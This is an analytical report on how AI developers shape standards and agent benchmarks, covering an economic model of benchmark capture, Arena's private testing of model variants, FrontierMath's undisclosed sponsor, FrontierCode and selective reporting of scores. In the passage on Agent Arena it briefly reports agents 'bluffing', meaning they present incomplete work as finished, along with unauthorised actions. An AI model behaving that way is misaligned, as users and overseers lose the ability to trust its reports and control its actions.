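Submitting a written comment takes few resources. The Box Commons, a little-known organisation, answered this consultation and at least two others from NIST. But comments still take time, and in 2026 the deadlines came close together. NIST asked for views on agent security by 9 March, registrations for listening sessions by 20 March, comments on AI 800-2 by 31 March and comments on agent identity by 2 April. A large developer can give each of these to a different team, while a passengers' group would probably have to choose one.

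Taking part in a standards committee costs far more. If a charity's representative spends two days a month on a standard for three years, at €400 a day, the charity pays €28,800 before travel. In return, it gets a small say in one document, which may not cover the issue it cares about. The same sum is trivial for a company whose products must meet the standard. The European Union tries to correct this imbalance by funding some consumer, worker and environmental organisations to take part, but they have no vote.

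In a 2025 investigation called *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55 per cent of JTC 21's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies and only about a tenth came from civil society. These figures are limited evidence of capture. "Companies" include small firms and businesses that buy AI, whose interests often conflict with those of the big developers. Headcounts also matter less under consensus rules than in a simple vote. Most importantly, the count doesn't show which proposals won. To show that, somebody would have to compare successive drafts and find requirements that became weaker after companies objected.

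For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen brought up agenda-setting, in which companies steer what policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten the capture of academic research, and nine the management of the information that policymakers receive. These counts reflect the experts' concerns rather than how often each kind of influence occurs, and the interviews covered AI policy in general. Still, they suggest that looking for lobbying only once a standards committee meets may miss earlier influence.

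The NIST documents give this some support. NFHA found that the decisive choices come in the first part of AI 800-2, and CAISI wrote that part after working with leading developers and before consulting the public. The listening sessions for the agent initiative were about barriers to adopting AI, a natural topic for companies that sell it. People harmed by an agent's mistakes could attend, but they would have to argue that the sessions should address a different question.

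FedScoop reports that NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with the agency, has dropped "safety" from its name and is looking for new members to suit a different scope. NIST describes the consortium's focus as innovation and adoption, with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. Universities and charities could join the technical work through these groups, if enough of them can spare the staff.

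### What developers know and committees don't

The usual defence of developers' influence is that committees can't write good standards without them. The Frontier Model Forum offered NIST "the technical expertise of our member firms", and that expertise is useful. Anthropic's engineers noticed how much computing resources affect Terminal-Bench scores, which a committee of professors and officials might never have noticed. Without developers, such a committee could also require something impossible, or standardise a test that was already too easy for the developers' latest models.

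This argument supports consulting developers more strongly than it supports letting them lead. According to NIST's outline, a developer knows its model well but is unlikely to know how resellers and customers will use it, while the end user knows the requirements but lacks the technical insight. By that reasoning, a committee with too few users is as badly informed as one with too few developers. In NFHA's trial, for example, housing specialists knew to look for racial steering, which existing benchmarks didn't test for.

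A committee can check some of what a developer tells it. If a company claimed that five attempts per task would cost too much, the committee could compare that claim with the costs published by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Runs there averaged less than two dollars, so five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost under $1,000. Longer tasks cost more, but public projects publish those costs too. Claims about unreleased models are much harder to check, so the committee has to trust the developer or arrange for someone else to get access.

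## Why developers gain from shaping the benchmarks they are judged by

A developer that advises a standards committee or contributes tasks to a benchmark usually has some idea of how its own agent will score. It can raise that score by building a better agent, training the agent for the test, or getting the test changed. Esposito and Zhang offer a small economic model of how much effort a developer will put into changing the test.

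### The capture model

The model has one equation for the weight of a test item and one for the developer's payoff:

ωⱼ = ωⱼ⁰ + λ × ℓᵢ × aᵢⱼ

Πᵢ = R(sᵢ) − C(e_q, e_b) − κ(ℓᵢ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ωⱼ⁰ and ωⱼ | The weight of item j before and after influence |
| ℓᵢ | How much effort developer i puts into influence |
| λ | How far each unit of effort moves the weights (zero if nobody can influence the design) |
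| aᵢⱼ | Whether item j suits developer i's strengths |
| R(sᵢ) | The reward for a score of sᵢ, such as sales or easier regulatory approval |
| C(e_q, e_b) | The cost of real improvements (e_q) and of training for the benchmark (e_b) |
| κ(ℓᵢ) | The cost of the influence effort |
| Πᵢ | What the developer has left |

The developer should keep adding influence until another unit would cost as much as it brings in. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the incentive grows with the stakes (the extra reward for a higher score) and with λ (how open the design process is to influence).

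The stakes of benchmark results are already considerable. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top scores on tests such as ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that several provisions of the EU's AI Act refer to benchmarks.

However, Esposito and Zhang's model assumes, but does not show, that developers benefit from influencing a benchmark. In their equations, a score is the agent's true quality plus bias and random error, and the weights affect only the size of the random error. Giving more weight to items that suit a developer therefore doesn't raise its expected score. It may even make the benchmark more accurate, because the other weights don't have to fall. The model is easy to fix by making the score a weighted average of results on different kinds of task,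 as it is on many benchmarks. Their conclusion then follows.

### A worked example

Suppose agent A solves 80 per cent of coding tasks and 40 per cent of customer-service tasks, and agent B does the reverse. With equal weights, both score 60. With a weight of 70 per cent on coding and 30 on customer service, the scores are:

A: 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68

B: 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 80 = 52

A now leads by 16 points, although neither agent has changed.

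Each percentage point of weight that moves to coding adds 0.4 points to A's score. Suppose that a point of score is worth $1 million to A's developer, that a unit of effort moves the weights by two percentage points, and that influence costs $40,000 times the square of the effort. The developer does best with ten units of effort, which produce exactly the 70/30 split. The other rows change one assumption at a time:

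| Assumption | Effort | Weights | A's score | Extra reward | Cost of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | 70/30 | 68 | $8m | $4m |
| A point of score is worth $2m | 20 | 90/10 | 76 | $32m | $16m |
| A unit of effort moves the weights by one point | 5 | 55/45 | 62 | $2m | $1m |

Halving the stakes halves the shift in the weights, while halving λ cuts the shift by three quarters, because each unit of effort moves the weights less and the developer also makes less effort. That would be a good reason to work on the design process before the stakes, but the exact proportions depend on the invented cost formula.

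### How much weights matter on real benchmarks

Four agent benchmarks include checks of how their rankings change under other weightings, and most of the rankings were fairly stable. The top four of seven models on *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents that run an online shop, were the same under three weightings. The top three of 15 on *NFTBench* (2026), where agents carry out tasks with digital collectibles, were also the same under three weightings. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which covers investment banking, reports a fairly stable ranking. The largest change was on *Dual Exam* (2026). When its four domains counted equally, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from sixth place to second, although GPT 6 Astra stayed first.

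Agents A and B are an extreme case because their strengths are exact opposites. Real agents that do well on one kind of task often do well on others, so the weights matter less. The weights matter most when two systems have close scores. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored language models using only the items that showed little sign of favouring one model family. It found that on four benchmarks, between 30.9 and 47.1 per cent of the pairs of models within a percentage point of each other swapped places. Leading developers often compete over gaps of that size.

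Equal weights aren't a neutral starting point either. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model a benchmark designer who wants to benefit society and a developer that responds to the weights by deciding what to improve. With a single item, the best weight is:

v = x × w / (x + r × s)

Here w is the item's value to society, x is how easily the developer can improve on it, s is the noise in the result and r is the developer's dislike of risk. If there is no noise, the item's weight should equal w. If r × s equals x, the weight should be half of w. So a weight of 70 per cent on coding could be the right choice for the public, even if A's developer suggested it.

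### Bending a benchmark without touching the weights

Leaving an item out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, and Esposito and Zhang suspect that this is the more common form of capture. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, tested the effects of reweighting and of leaving benchmarks out on a leaderboard that averaged six benchmarks for 4,576 language models. The top model changed in 38 per cent of 10,000 random weightings, and in 12 per cent when the weights stayed near equal. The choice of benchmarks affected the ranking more than the weights did.

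Developers can influence at least six decisions without changing a weight:

| Decision | A choice that would help agent A |
|---|---|
| Which capabilities to test | Test coding and leave out customer service |
| Which tasks to include | Pick customer-service tasks that a short program can solve |
| What tools and budget to allow | Allow very long attempts, if A uses the time better than B |
| Which baseline to use | Compare A with last year's agents, or run B with a basic scaffold |
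| Which results to publish | Announce only the coding score |
| When to retire the benchmark | Drop the coding test as soon as B catches up |

A study of another kind of software, time series forecasting, shows how much the choice of test datasets can affect which method looks best. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) compared 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. By choosing just four datasets, about as many as most papers in that field use, a researcher could make any one of six methods look best. Using six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40 per cent.

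Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, varied more of the design in a comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. They considered nine selections of datasets, two performance measures, four ways to fill in missing results and four ways to combine scores, which makes 288 defensible designs. Eight of the 13 methods came first under at least one design, and ten came last or tied for last under at least one. An agent that is far better than its rivals would presumably come first under most designs, so these results apply mainly to close contests.

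Selective publication is easier to observe in AI itself. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records the 231 benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of these, 63.2 per cent appeared in only one developer's announcements. Some probably test a language or feature that only one company cares about. Still, a buyer who reads two announcements will often find few scores to compare, and can't see which results either company left out.

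### Why no bad faith is needed

Nießl and colleagues think very few researchers intend to cheat. They simulated a researcher who makes one design decision at a time and always keeps the option that most helps a favoured method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and 11 needed no more than two changes. Each change might look like a reasonable correction, especially to someone who already believes in the method.

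Agent developers can make the same mistake. If most of A's customers are programmers, its developer may sincerely believe that coding deserves 70 per cent of the weight. The developer's engineers will find coding tasks easier to write, and will probably look harder for faults in the tasks that A fails.

A benchmark can mislead buyers even when no developer tries to influence it. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six developers and 51 groups of customers. Scores could rise above customer satisfaction without anyone planning to game the tests. This happened when the benchmarks rewarded abilities other than those customers needed, and developers learned that working on the benchmarks raised scores faster. The researchers acknowledge that they built this mismatch into the simulation, so it illustrates how the problem can arise but can't show how common it is.

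In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) also think that most developers mean well, but they call the current system an "avoidable" injustice because the largest companies could make it fairer and haven't. This is a serious criticism, but it doesn't allege capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because their definition requires intent.

### Who pays for a good benchmark

A valid benchmark helps everyone who relies on its scores, whether or not they paid for it, so Esposito and Zhang treat it as a public good. Society should keep investing in a benchmark until another dollar buys only a dollar of benefit. A private builder receives only a fraction of that benefit and so stops investing too early. Esposito and Zhang expect the problem to get worse, because better agents need harder tasks, which cost more to write.

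Suppose a good agent benchmark costs $2 million to build and is worth a total of $10 million to buyers, researchers and regulators. A company that receives a tenth of that benefit would lose $1 million by building it. A developer that also expects to earn $1.5 million from a flattering score would gain $500,000, so it builds the benchmark. The public then has a slanted benchmark instead of none. If the slant reduces the benchmark's value by less than $10 million, the public is still better off, and the result is at worst what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture.

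Some evidence fits this account. Baack and colleagues found that 43.9 per cent of the highlighted benchmarks' authors worked in industry and 39.0 per cent in universities. Among benchmarks published in 2025 and highlighted by Western developers, industry's share of authors was 64.5 per cent. However, "industry" includes companies that don't build models, and a count of authors doesn't show who funded the benchmarks.

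The public-good argument also has limits. Academics build benchmarks to earn citations, governments fund some, and a company can charge for access to a secret test. Developers already mention hundreds of benchmarks in their reports, so any shortage must be of benchmarks that are carefully checked and maintained.

### What the model leaves out

Esposito and Zhang don't measure λ, the reward for a higher score or the cost of influence. Their data cover what experts earn, not how developers behave. Their later result on transparency also follows from effects they assume. Branford and Kraft criticise OpenAI's undisclosed funding of the FrontierMath benchmark. Individual cases like this show that influence is possible, but not how much it raises a developer's score.

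The model also assumes that only one developer tries to influence the benchmark. In the worked example, B's developer has just as much to gain from customer-service tasks. If it also makes ten units of effort, the weights return to 50/50, both agents score 60 and each developer has wasted $4 million. Rivals can therefore keep a benchmark balanced, but they have to spend money to do it. Esposito and Zhang expect competitors to challenge slanted benchmarks if the builders have to disclose how they made them. A university group or a small developer may not have $4 million to spend, though, so competition works best as a check between companies of similar size.

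Rivalry between developers doesn't protect a benchmark when they all benefit from the same change. Suppose the benchmark has a third group of tasks, which test whether an agent asks permission before it changes a booking, and both agents pass only 20 per cent of them. With equal weights on the three groups, both score about 47. If the maintainers drop the permission tasks, both score 60. The ranking doesn't change, so neither developer has a reason to object, but passengers lose the only figure showing that both agents usually fail to ask permission.

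Developers' common interest may already influence which tests become popular. Baack and colleagues examined the most commonly highlighted tests of general knowledge and found that results from many of them are presented as signs of progress towards human-level AI, with little attention to whether the tests measure what they are supposed to. Presenting results this way suits the whole industry. But developers also publish results on safety tests that make them look bad, so their common interest isn't the only influence on what they report.

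### The case for developers' help

Esposito and Zhang's own account of difficult test items gives a good reason to involve developers. They argue that a highly qualified lawyer who doesn't know how AI systems fail will struggle to write tasks that distinguish between the best systems. Developers see more of these failures than anyone else, and they can afford audits like the ones OpenAI ran on SWE-bench Verified.

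A developer's knowledge of where its agent fails is also an argument against letting it shape the benchmark, because it knows which tasks to avoid. Nießl and colleagues say that whoever runs a neutral comparison should be equally familiar with every method in it. No developer can meet that standard, because it knows its own agent far better than its rivals' and will usually get better results from it, even when it tries to be fair.

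As with formal standards, there is a stronger case for consulting developers than for letting them lead. A developer can write hard tasks, report a broken grader or explain a timeout without deciding how much weight coding gets or which scores to publish.

### Telling capture from expertise

A developer's gain from a benchmark change is little evidence of capture, since a correct repair can raise its score too. Better evidence would come from rescoring the agents under many reasonable designs, as Nießl and colleagues did. If agent A comes first under 250 of 288 designs, its developer's preferences hardly matter, but if it comes first under only 12 and its developer argued for one of those, the developer should have to explain that choice. A publicly registered plan would also help to show that nobody chose the design to fit the results.

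Evaluators can also check whether an agent does unusually well on tasks its own developer wrote. Suppose A solves 70 per cent of its developer's tasks and 60 per cent of the rest, while rival agents average 55 and 50 per cent. The rivals' scores suggest that the developer's tasks are about five points easier, which leaves about five points of A's ten-point gap unexplained. *NFTBench* makes a similar comparison, grouping success rates by the vendor that proposed each task, but warns that overlapping samples and differences in difficulty limit what it can show about bias. Even a clear advantage might only mean that the developer wrote tasks about work it knows well.

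The most useful evidence would come from outside the benchmark. If A's developer persuades the maintainers to adopt the 70/30 weights, somebody could spend six months following companies that use both agents to see whether the old or the new scores better predict how much work the agents complete. If the new scores do, the developer's advice improved the benchmark, even if the developer profited from it. If the new scores predict worse, and the developer's records show that it expected this, that would be a strong case that the developer had captured the benchmark.

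## Documented cases of developer influence on benchmarks

No documented case has evidence that complete. The public record is mostly contracts, rule changes and outside audits, and it rarely shows what a developer intended. The best-documented case concerns Arena, a website where the public votes on AI models.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena began in 2023 as a research project called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena then fits a Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rate players in sports and online games. If R stands for a model's rating, the chance that A beats B is:

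P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the votes between them, and a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent. Arena's software calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes, so a win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models can be compared even if they were never matched against each other. For example, if A beats B 64 per cent of the time and B beats C equally often, A should be rated 200 points above C and win about 76 per cent of the votes between them.

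The method assumes that each rating comes from a fair sample of a model's results. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena had broken this assumption. They analysed two million votes, cast between January 2024 and April 2025, on 243 models from 42 developers. These were chat models rather than agents.

### Publishing the best of many scores

Arena let developers test unreleased models under codenames, see the ratings privately and publish only the version they preferred. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's vision leaderboard. The researchers found none from academic groups.

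This helps a developer even if all its variants are equally good. Suppose it submits identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1,200, and each copy gets 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents. Luck alone gives each rating a standard error of about 11 points, or about 6 points with 3,000 votes. Some copies will come out too high and others too low, and the developer publishes the highest:

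| Copies tested | Expected best rating, 1,000 votes each | Expected best rating, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 | 1,204 |
| 10 | 1,217 | 1,210 |
| 27 | 1,222 | 1,213 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 1,214 |

The whole gain is luck, so it disappears if Arena starts again with new votes. If Arena instead adds 2,000 new votes to the 3,000 old ones, about three fifths of the gain remains, which would be about 8 of the 13 points with 27 copies.

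Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site with two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the error margins of the identical copies overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that is allowed to hide the lower score can use noise to get a higher rank. The pair of copies shows how this happens, though it is far too small a sample to show how large the benefit usually is.

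The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are less convincing. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants but also a gain of about 50 points from 20. These figures can't both describe the same simulation, because more variants should bring a larger gain. Arena also objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily, and the spread determines the result. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. Luck alone therefore probably adds 10 to 25 points, enough to reorder closely matched models but much less than 100.

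Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best may be genuine. Arena considers this a benefit because its votes help developers find their best model, but the model voters prefer isn't necessarily the best for other work. When Meta released Llama 4, its Arena entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised, and that Meta's reading of the policy didn't match what Arena expected (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena released more than 2,000 of the votes for inspection and added the public version of the model.

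### Unequal access to Arena's data

Developers also learn what Arena's visitors ask. A developer that runs its own model for the site sees every request sent to it, while one whose model runs on another company's service could ask Arena for only 20 per cent of its data. Developers also receive more requests if they test more variants; when Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

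Arena also showed some models much more often than others. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's votes, while those from Reka, a small company, appeared in at most 3.3 per cent. Arena had nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but officially listed only 47 as retired. The researchers estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while the 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent.

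To test whether Arena data would help, the researchers trained versions of one model on different data mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result isn't a gain on Arena itself. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6 per cent correlation with Arena's. That is reasonable, but a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that training for one test helps equally on the other. The experiment shows what a developer could gain from the data, but not that Google or OpenAI used it this way.

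The two sides also argued about how much data open models received, though they hardly disagree on the numbers. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8 per cent and said the true share was 40.9 per cent. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models, and the researchers' own estimates come to 38.6 per cent when open-weight models are included.

### Arena's reply and its present rules

Arena denied favouring anyone. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as its systems could handle, and that large companies submitted more because they built more models. It also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests the earlier policy hadn't made this clear.

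Several of the critics also had a stake, because they work for Cohere, a model developer that had complained to Arena that one of its own models was appearing too rarely. Arena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues said that Cohere's private variants on the main site were part of their experiments. Their paper disclosed Cohere's submissions, and most of its findings come from data rather than from the company's complaint.

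Arena's rules of April 2026 adopt some of the critics' proposals:

| Proposal in 2025 | Rule in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Not adopted: Arena gives private results only to the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Not adopted: developers may test several, as capacity allows |
| List every retired model | Adopted |
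| Show models according to how uncertain their ratings are | Partly adopted: public models usually have equal chances, but new and leading ones may appear more often |

When Arena has tested a model before release, it also marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This removes much of the luck, although the rules don't specify whether the old votes then drop out of the rating. Developers that offer a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release, a rule aimed at cases like Meta's.

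The Next Web (2026) reports that Arena had annualised revenue of $100 million in June 2026 from selling detailed performance data to model developers and other companies. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion by October. Arena thus earns its money partly from the developers whose models it ranks. It would lose that business if the public stopped trusting the rankings, which gives it some reason to resist pressure. None of these accounts describes a customer paying for a better rank.

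Meta's customised entry exploited a loose rule that Arena then tightened, so it wasn't capture. The private testing comes closer to capture, because it repeatedly moved the ratings away from what the public wants to know, to the benefit of the companies being rated. Singh and colleagues suspect that the problems grew out of gradual "concessions to certain large providers". But Carpenter and Moss's test also requires evidence that those companies brought the rules about, and nobody has published the correspondence that might show it. Even if the companies did bring the rules about, the capture would be weak, since users can still judge roughly how good a model is from a rating that is 20 points too high.

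### Arena's ranking of agents

Arena has also ranked agents since 4 June 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena says the new leaderboard, Agent Arena, assigns a randomly chosen model to each session and measures what happens while people use the agent for their own work, rather than asking them to compare two answers. It recorded 160,480 tasks in one week. If users confirmed success in 70 per cent of one model's tasks and the average over all models was 62 per cent, the model would be credited with an eight-point improvement. Without random assignment, one model might get easier tasks than the others.

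The first version averaged five signals:

- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user praised the agent more than they complained
- whether the agent carried out corrections
- how quickly it recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to use a tool that doesn't exist

Three of the five depend on the user's opinion of the work, which can be wrong. Arena found that agents occasionally present incomplete work as finished, which it calls "bluffing". A developer that trained its agent to earn approval might encourage this. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures failures such as unauthorised actions and deceptive claims of completion.

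Arena has also redefined some signals, with large effects on the ranking. The original score for following corrections measured only how often the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. An agent that made ten mistakes in 100 turns and fixed five would have scored 50 per cent, while one that made 40 and fixed 30 would have scored 75 per cent, despite leaving twice as many mistakes unfixed. Since 30 September, the score has also counted turns that the agent gets right the first time. Arena noted that the newest leading models had been at a disadvantage under the old definition. On 12 October it also changed the signal for failed commands, and many models moved in the ranking.

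Both changes make sense and presumably helped some of Arena's customers. Arena gave its reasons in the changelog and promised to recalculate scores, which is more than most benchmark operators offer, but the changelog doesn't show whether a developer asked for either change.

### FrontierMath and its undisclosed sponsor

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. It mainly tests reasoning, though models can run Python code while they work. Epoch AI announced it in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. The connection became public when OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 25.2 per cent, up from a previous best of 2.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Many of the more than 60 mathematicians who helped write the problems hadn't known who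 the sponsor was.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had all the questions and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still finalising as a holdout. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's role publicly. It requested this before the November launch but received it only before the o3 announcement. The contract allowed Epoch AI to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI accepted that it should have told them.

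OpenAI could therefore have trained a model on the problems or used them to choose between versions of a model. It denied using them to guide the development of o1 or o3. There is no public evidence that it used them in either way, and a jump from 2 to 25 per cent doesn't prove that it did, because a much better model would also produce such a jump.

The holdout allows a partial check, because a model that had learned the known solutions should do better on those 250 problems than on the 50 in the holdout. But with only 50 problems and a success rate of about 25 per cent, the difference would have to exceed roughly 13 points to be unlikely to arise by chance. The holdout could therefore expose wholesale memorisation, but would probably miss a smaller advantage. OpenAI also has the holdout questions, so in principle it could pay its own mathematicians to solve them.

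In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in the results of OpenAI's models. Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks, give all developers equal access and name its funders from the start. It still works for developers, and its list of paid work for 2026 includes an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI and an evaluation of a Google DeepMind system on the benchmark. It also lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder outside the industry. Others now disclose OpenAI's funding too, including Our World in Data in its description of FrontierMath.

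This was a serious conflict of interest, and for about a month readers could not have known about it. It wasn't capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, because nothing suggests that OpenAI changed the problems or the scoring to suit its models. The most troubling part is that OpenAI stood to gain from a good score and also decided when the public could learn of its role.

### FrontierCode, a benchmark from a company that sells agents

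FrontierCode does test agents. Its builder is Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version, which appeared in June 2026 and had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The people who maintain those projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and decided what would make them accept or reject a change. Older coding benchmarks mostly ask whether the code works. FrontierCode also asks whether the maintainer would merge it, meaning add it to the project:

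| Question | How the grader answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the change work? | It runs tests, and for complex tasks a language model first adapts them to the agent's design |
| Does it break anything or violate the project's formatting rules? | It runs the project's own checks |
| Are the agent's own tests any good? | It runs them on the old code, where they should fail |
| Does the change stay within its task? | It checks which files changed and by how much |
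| Is the code readable and in keeping with the project? | A language model grades it against written criteria |

Some criteria are "blockers". An agent that fails any blocker gets zero for the task. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

Blockers give the maintainer's taste a lot of influence over which solutions pass. One task asks for a new function to print all of the program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, but the solution fails because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. A careful maintainer might well object to this, but the task description never mentions long warnings, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified treated similar hidden requirements as faults. Lu and colleagues argue that a good agent should infer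 what the maintainer wants, as a human contributor would.

Cognition could have slanted the benchmark, because its researchers approve every task and it used Devin to look for weaknesses in the rubrics. It also keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't check the answer keys as Amazon's researchers did with τ-bench. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page about a later version, labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

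FrontierCode also has some real safeguards. The maintainers are outsiders with reputations of their own. Each task's author has to try to get a deliberately bad solution to pass, and then a good solution that differs from the reference to fail. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that the scores separate them. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode wrongly passes 81 per cent fewer solutions than SWE-Bench Pro, though elsewhere they apply the same figure to errors of all kinds and to "other leading benchmarks". Cognition made the comparison itself, and checking it would require access to the private tasks.

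In the first results on the 50 hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 per cent, GPT-5.5 6.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7. None of these models is Cognition's. However, Cognition ran each model five times at every available level of reasoning effort and reported only its best level. A model with more levels gets more chances at a lucky score, just like a developer with more variants on Arena. Averaging five runs keeps this effect small. The standard error of each average from run-to-run luck would be at most about two points, so a model with five equally good levels would gain up to 2.5 points, compared with 1.2 for a model with two. That difference is too small to explain Claude's lead, but it could account for much of the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

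Cognition released version 2.0 of the benchmark in October 2026, and developers have begun to cite it. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in the company's own comparison. None of this amounts to capture, because Cognition wrote a new test rather than influencing an existing one, and there is no sign that the test favours its products. Cognition may have more interest in the test's subject than in the ranking, since low scores suggest that companies need help with code quality, which a seller of coding agents can offer.

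### Choosing what to report at a launch

Developers have the most freedom in the results tables they publish with a new model, because nobody else needs to agree to them. A developer can highlight a benchmark that no rival reports, or leave out some of a benchmark's tasks, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified for technical reasons.

The best-of-many problem also applies to the choice of scaffold. Suppose a developer tests its agent with three equally good scaffolds, and each score has a standard error of three points. Reporting only the highest score adds about 2.5 points on average. An agent with a true score of 60 would then appear to beat a rival with a true score of 61 whose developer ran one test. The first developer may think it is only picking the right scaffold.

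Repeated testing has a similar effect over time. In their simulation of the AI market, Dave and colleagues assume that a developer's published score never falls, because the developer replaces it only with a higher one. Under that assumption, an unchanged agent tested monthly with the same three-point error would have a published score about five points too high after a year, and the rise would look like steady progress. Nobody has measured how often companies report scores this way, but the assumption is at least plausible, since companies seldom announce that their product has got worse.

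Public leaderboards also allow some choice in how a model is set up. Arena lets the developer of a public model choose its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Effort settings also vary between entries. In late September 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5.5 to Agent Arena at "High" and GPT 6 Sol at "Max", according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. On Arena's web development leaderboard, two OpenAI models are labelled "codex-harness", after OpenAI's own scaffold. Readers can see from the labels that the set-ups differ, but not how much of a score comes from the set-up.

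Selective reporting leaves the benchmark and its rules unchanged, so it isn't capture. But it can mislead a buyer just as much, and it is harder to detect because the evidence is in results that the developer never published.

### Benchmarks on which rivals win

Developers' work on benchmarks doesn't always favour their own models. Claude came first on OpenAI's GDPval, and Amazon's corrections to τ-bench helped GPT-5 most. A company that wanted only to advertise its own models would probably not have published either result.

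A rival's win on a developer's benchmark is limited evidence against bias. If the rival's agent is ten points better and the benchmark adds five points to its owner's score, the rival still wins by five and the result looks fair. The owner may also be willing to lose today on a test that suits the products it plans to sell next year. A better check would be to compare the ranking with one from an independent benchmark of similar work. If OpenAI's models consistently ranked higher on GDPval than on other tests of office work, there would be reason to suspect bias even though Claude won.

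## How evaluators can stay independent of the developers they assess

Epoch AI needed OpenAI's written permission to reveal that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Most outside evaluators depend on a developer in similar ways. Anyone with an account and a budget can test a released agent. But to test an unreleased one, or to find out how a developer trains and monitors its agents, an evaluator needs the developer's help, and the developer can set conditions.

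### What evaluators need and what developers can withhold

| What the evaluator needs | How the developer can use it as leverage |
|---|---|
| Access to models | Offer only the finished model, or stop inviting an evaluator after a critical report |
| Information about training, monitoring and incidents | Hand over the documents that support its case and keep quiet about the rest |
| Computing credits | Give enough for short tests but too few for long agent runs |
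| Money | Hire the evaluator again only if the last report was kind |
| Permission to publish | Remove evidence, or delay the report until after a launch |

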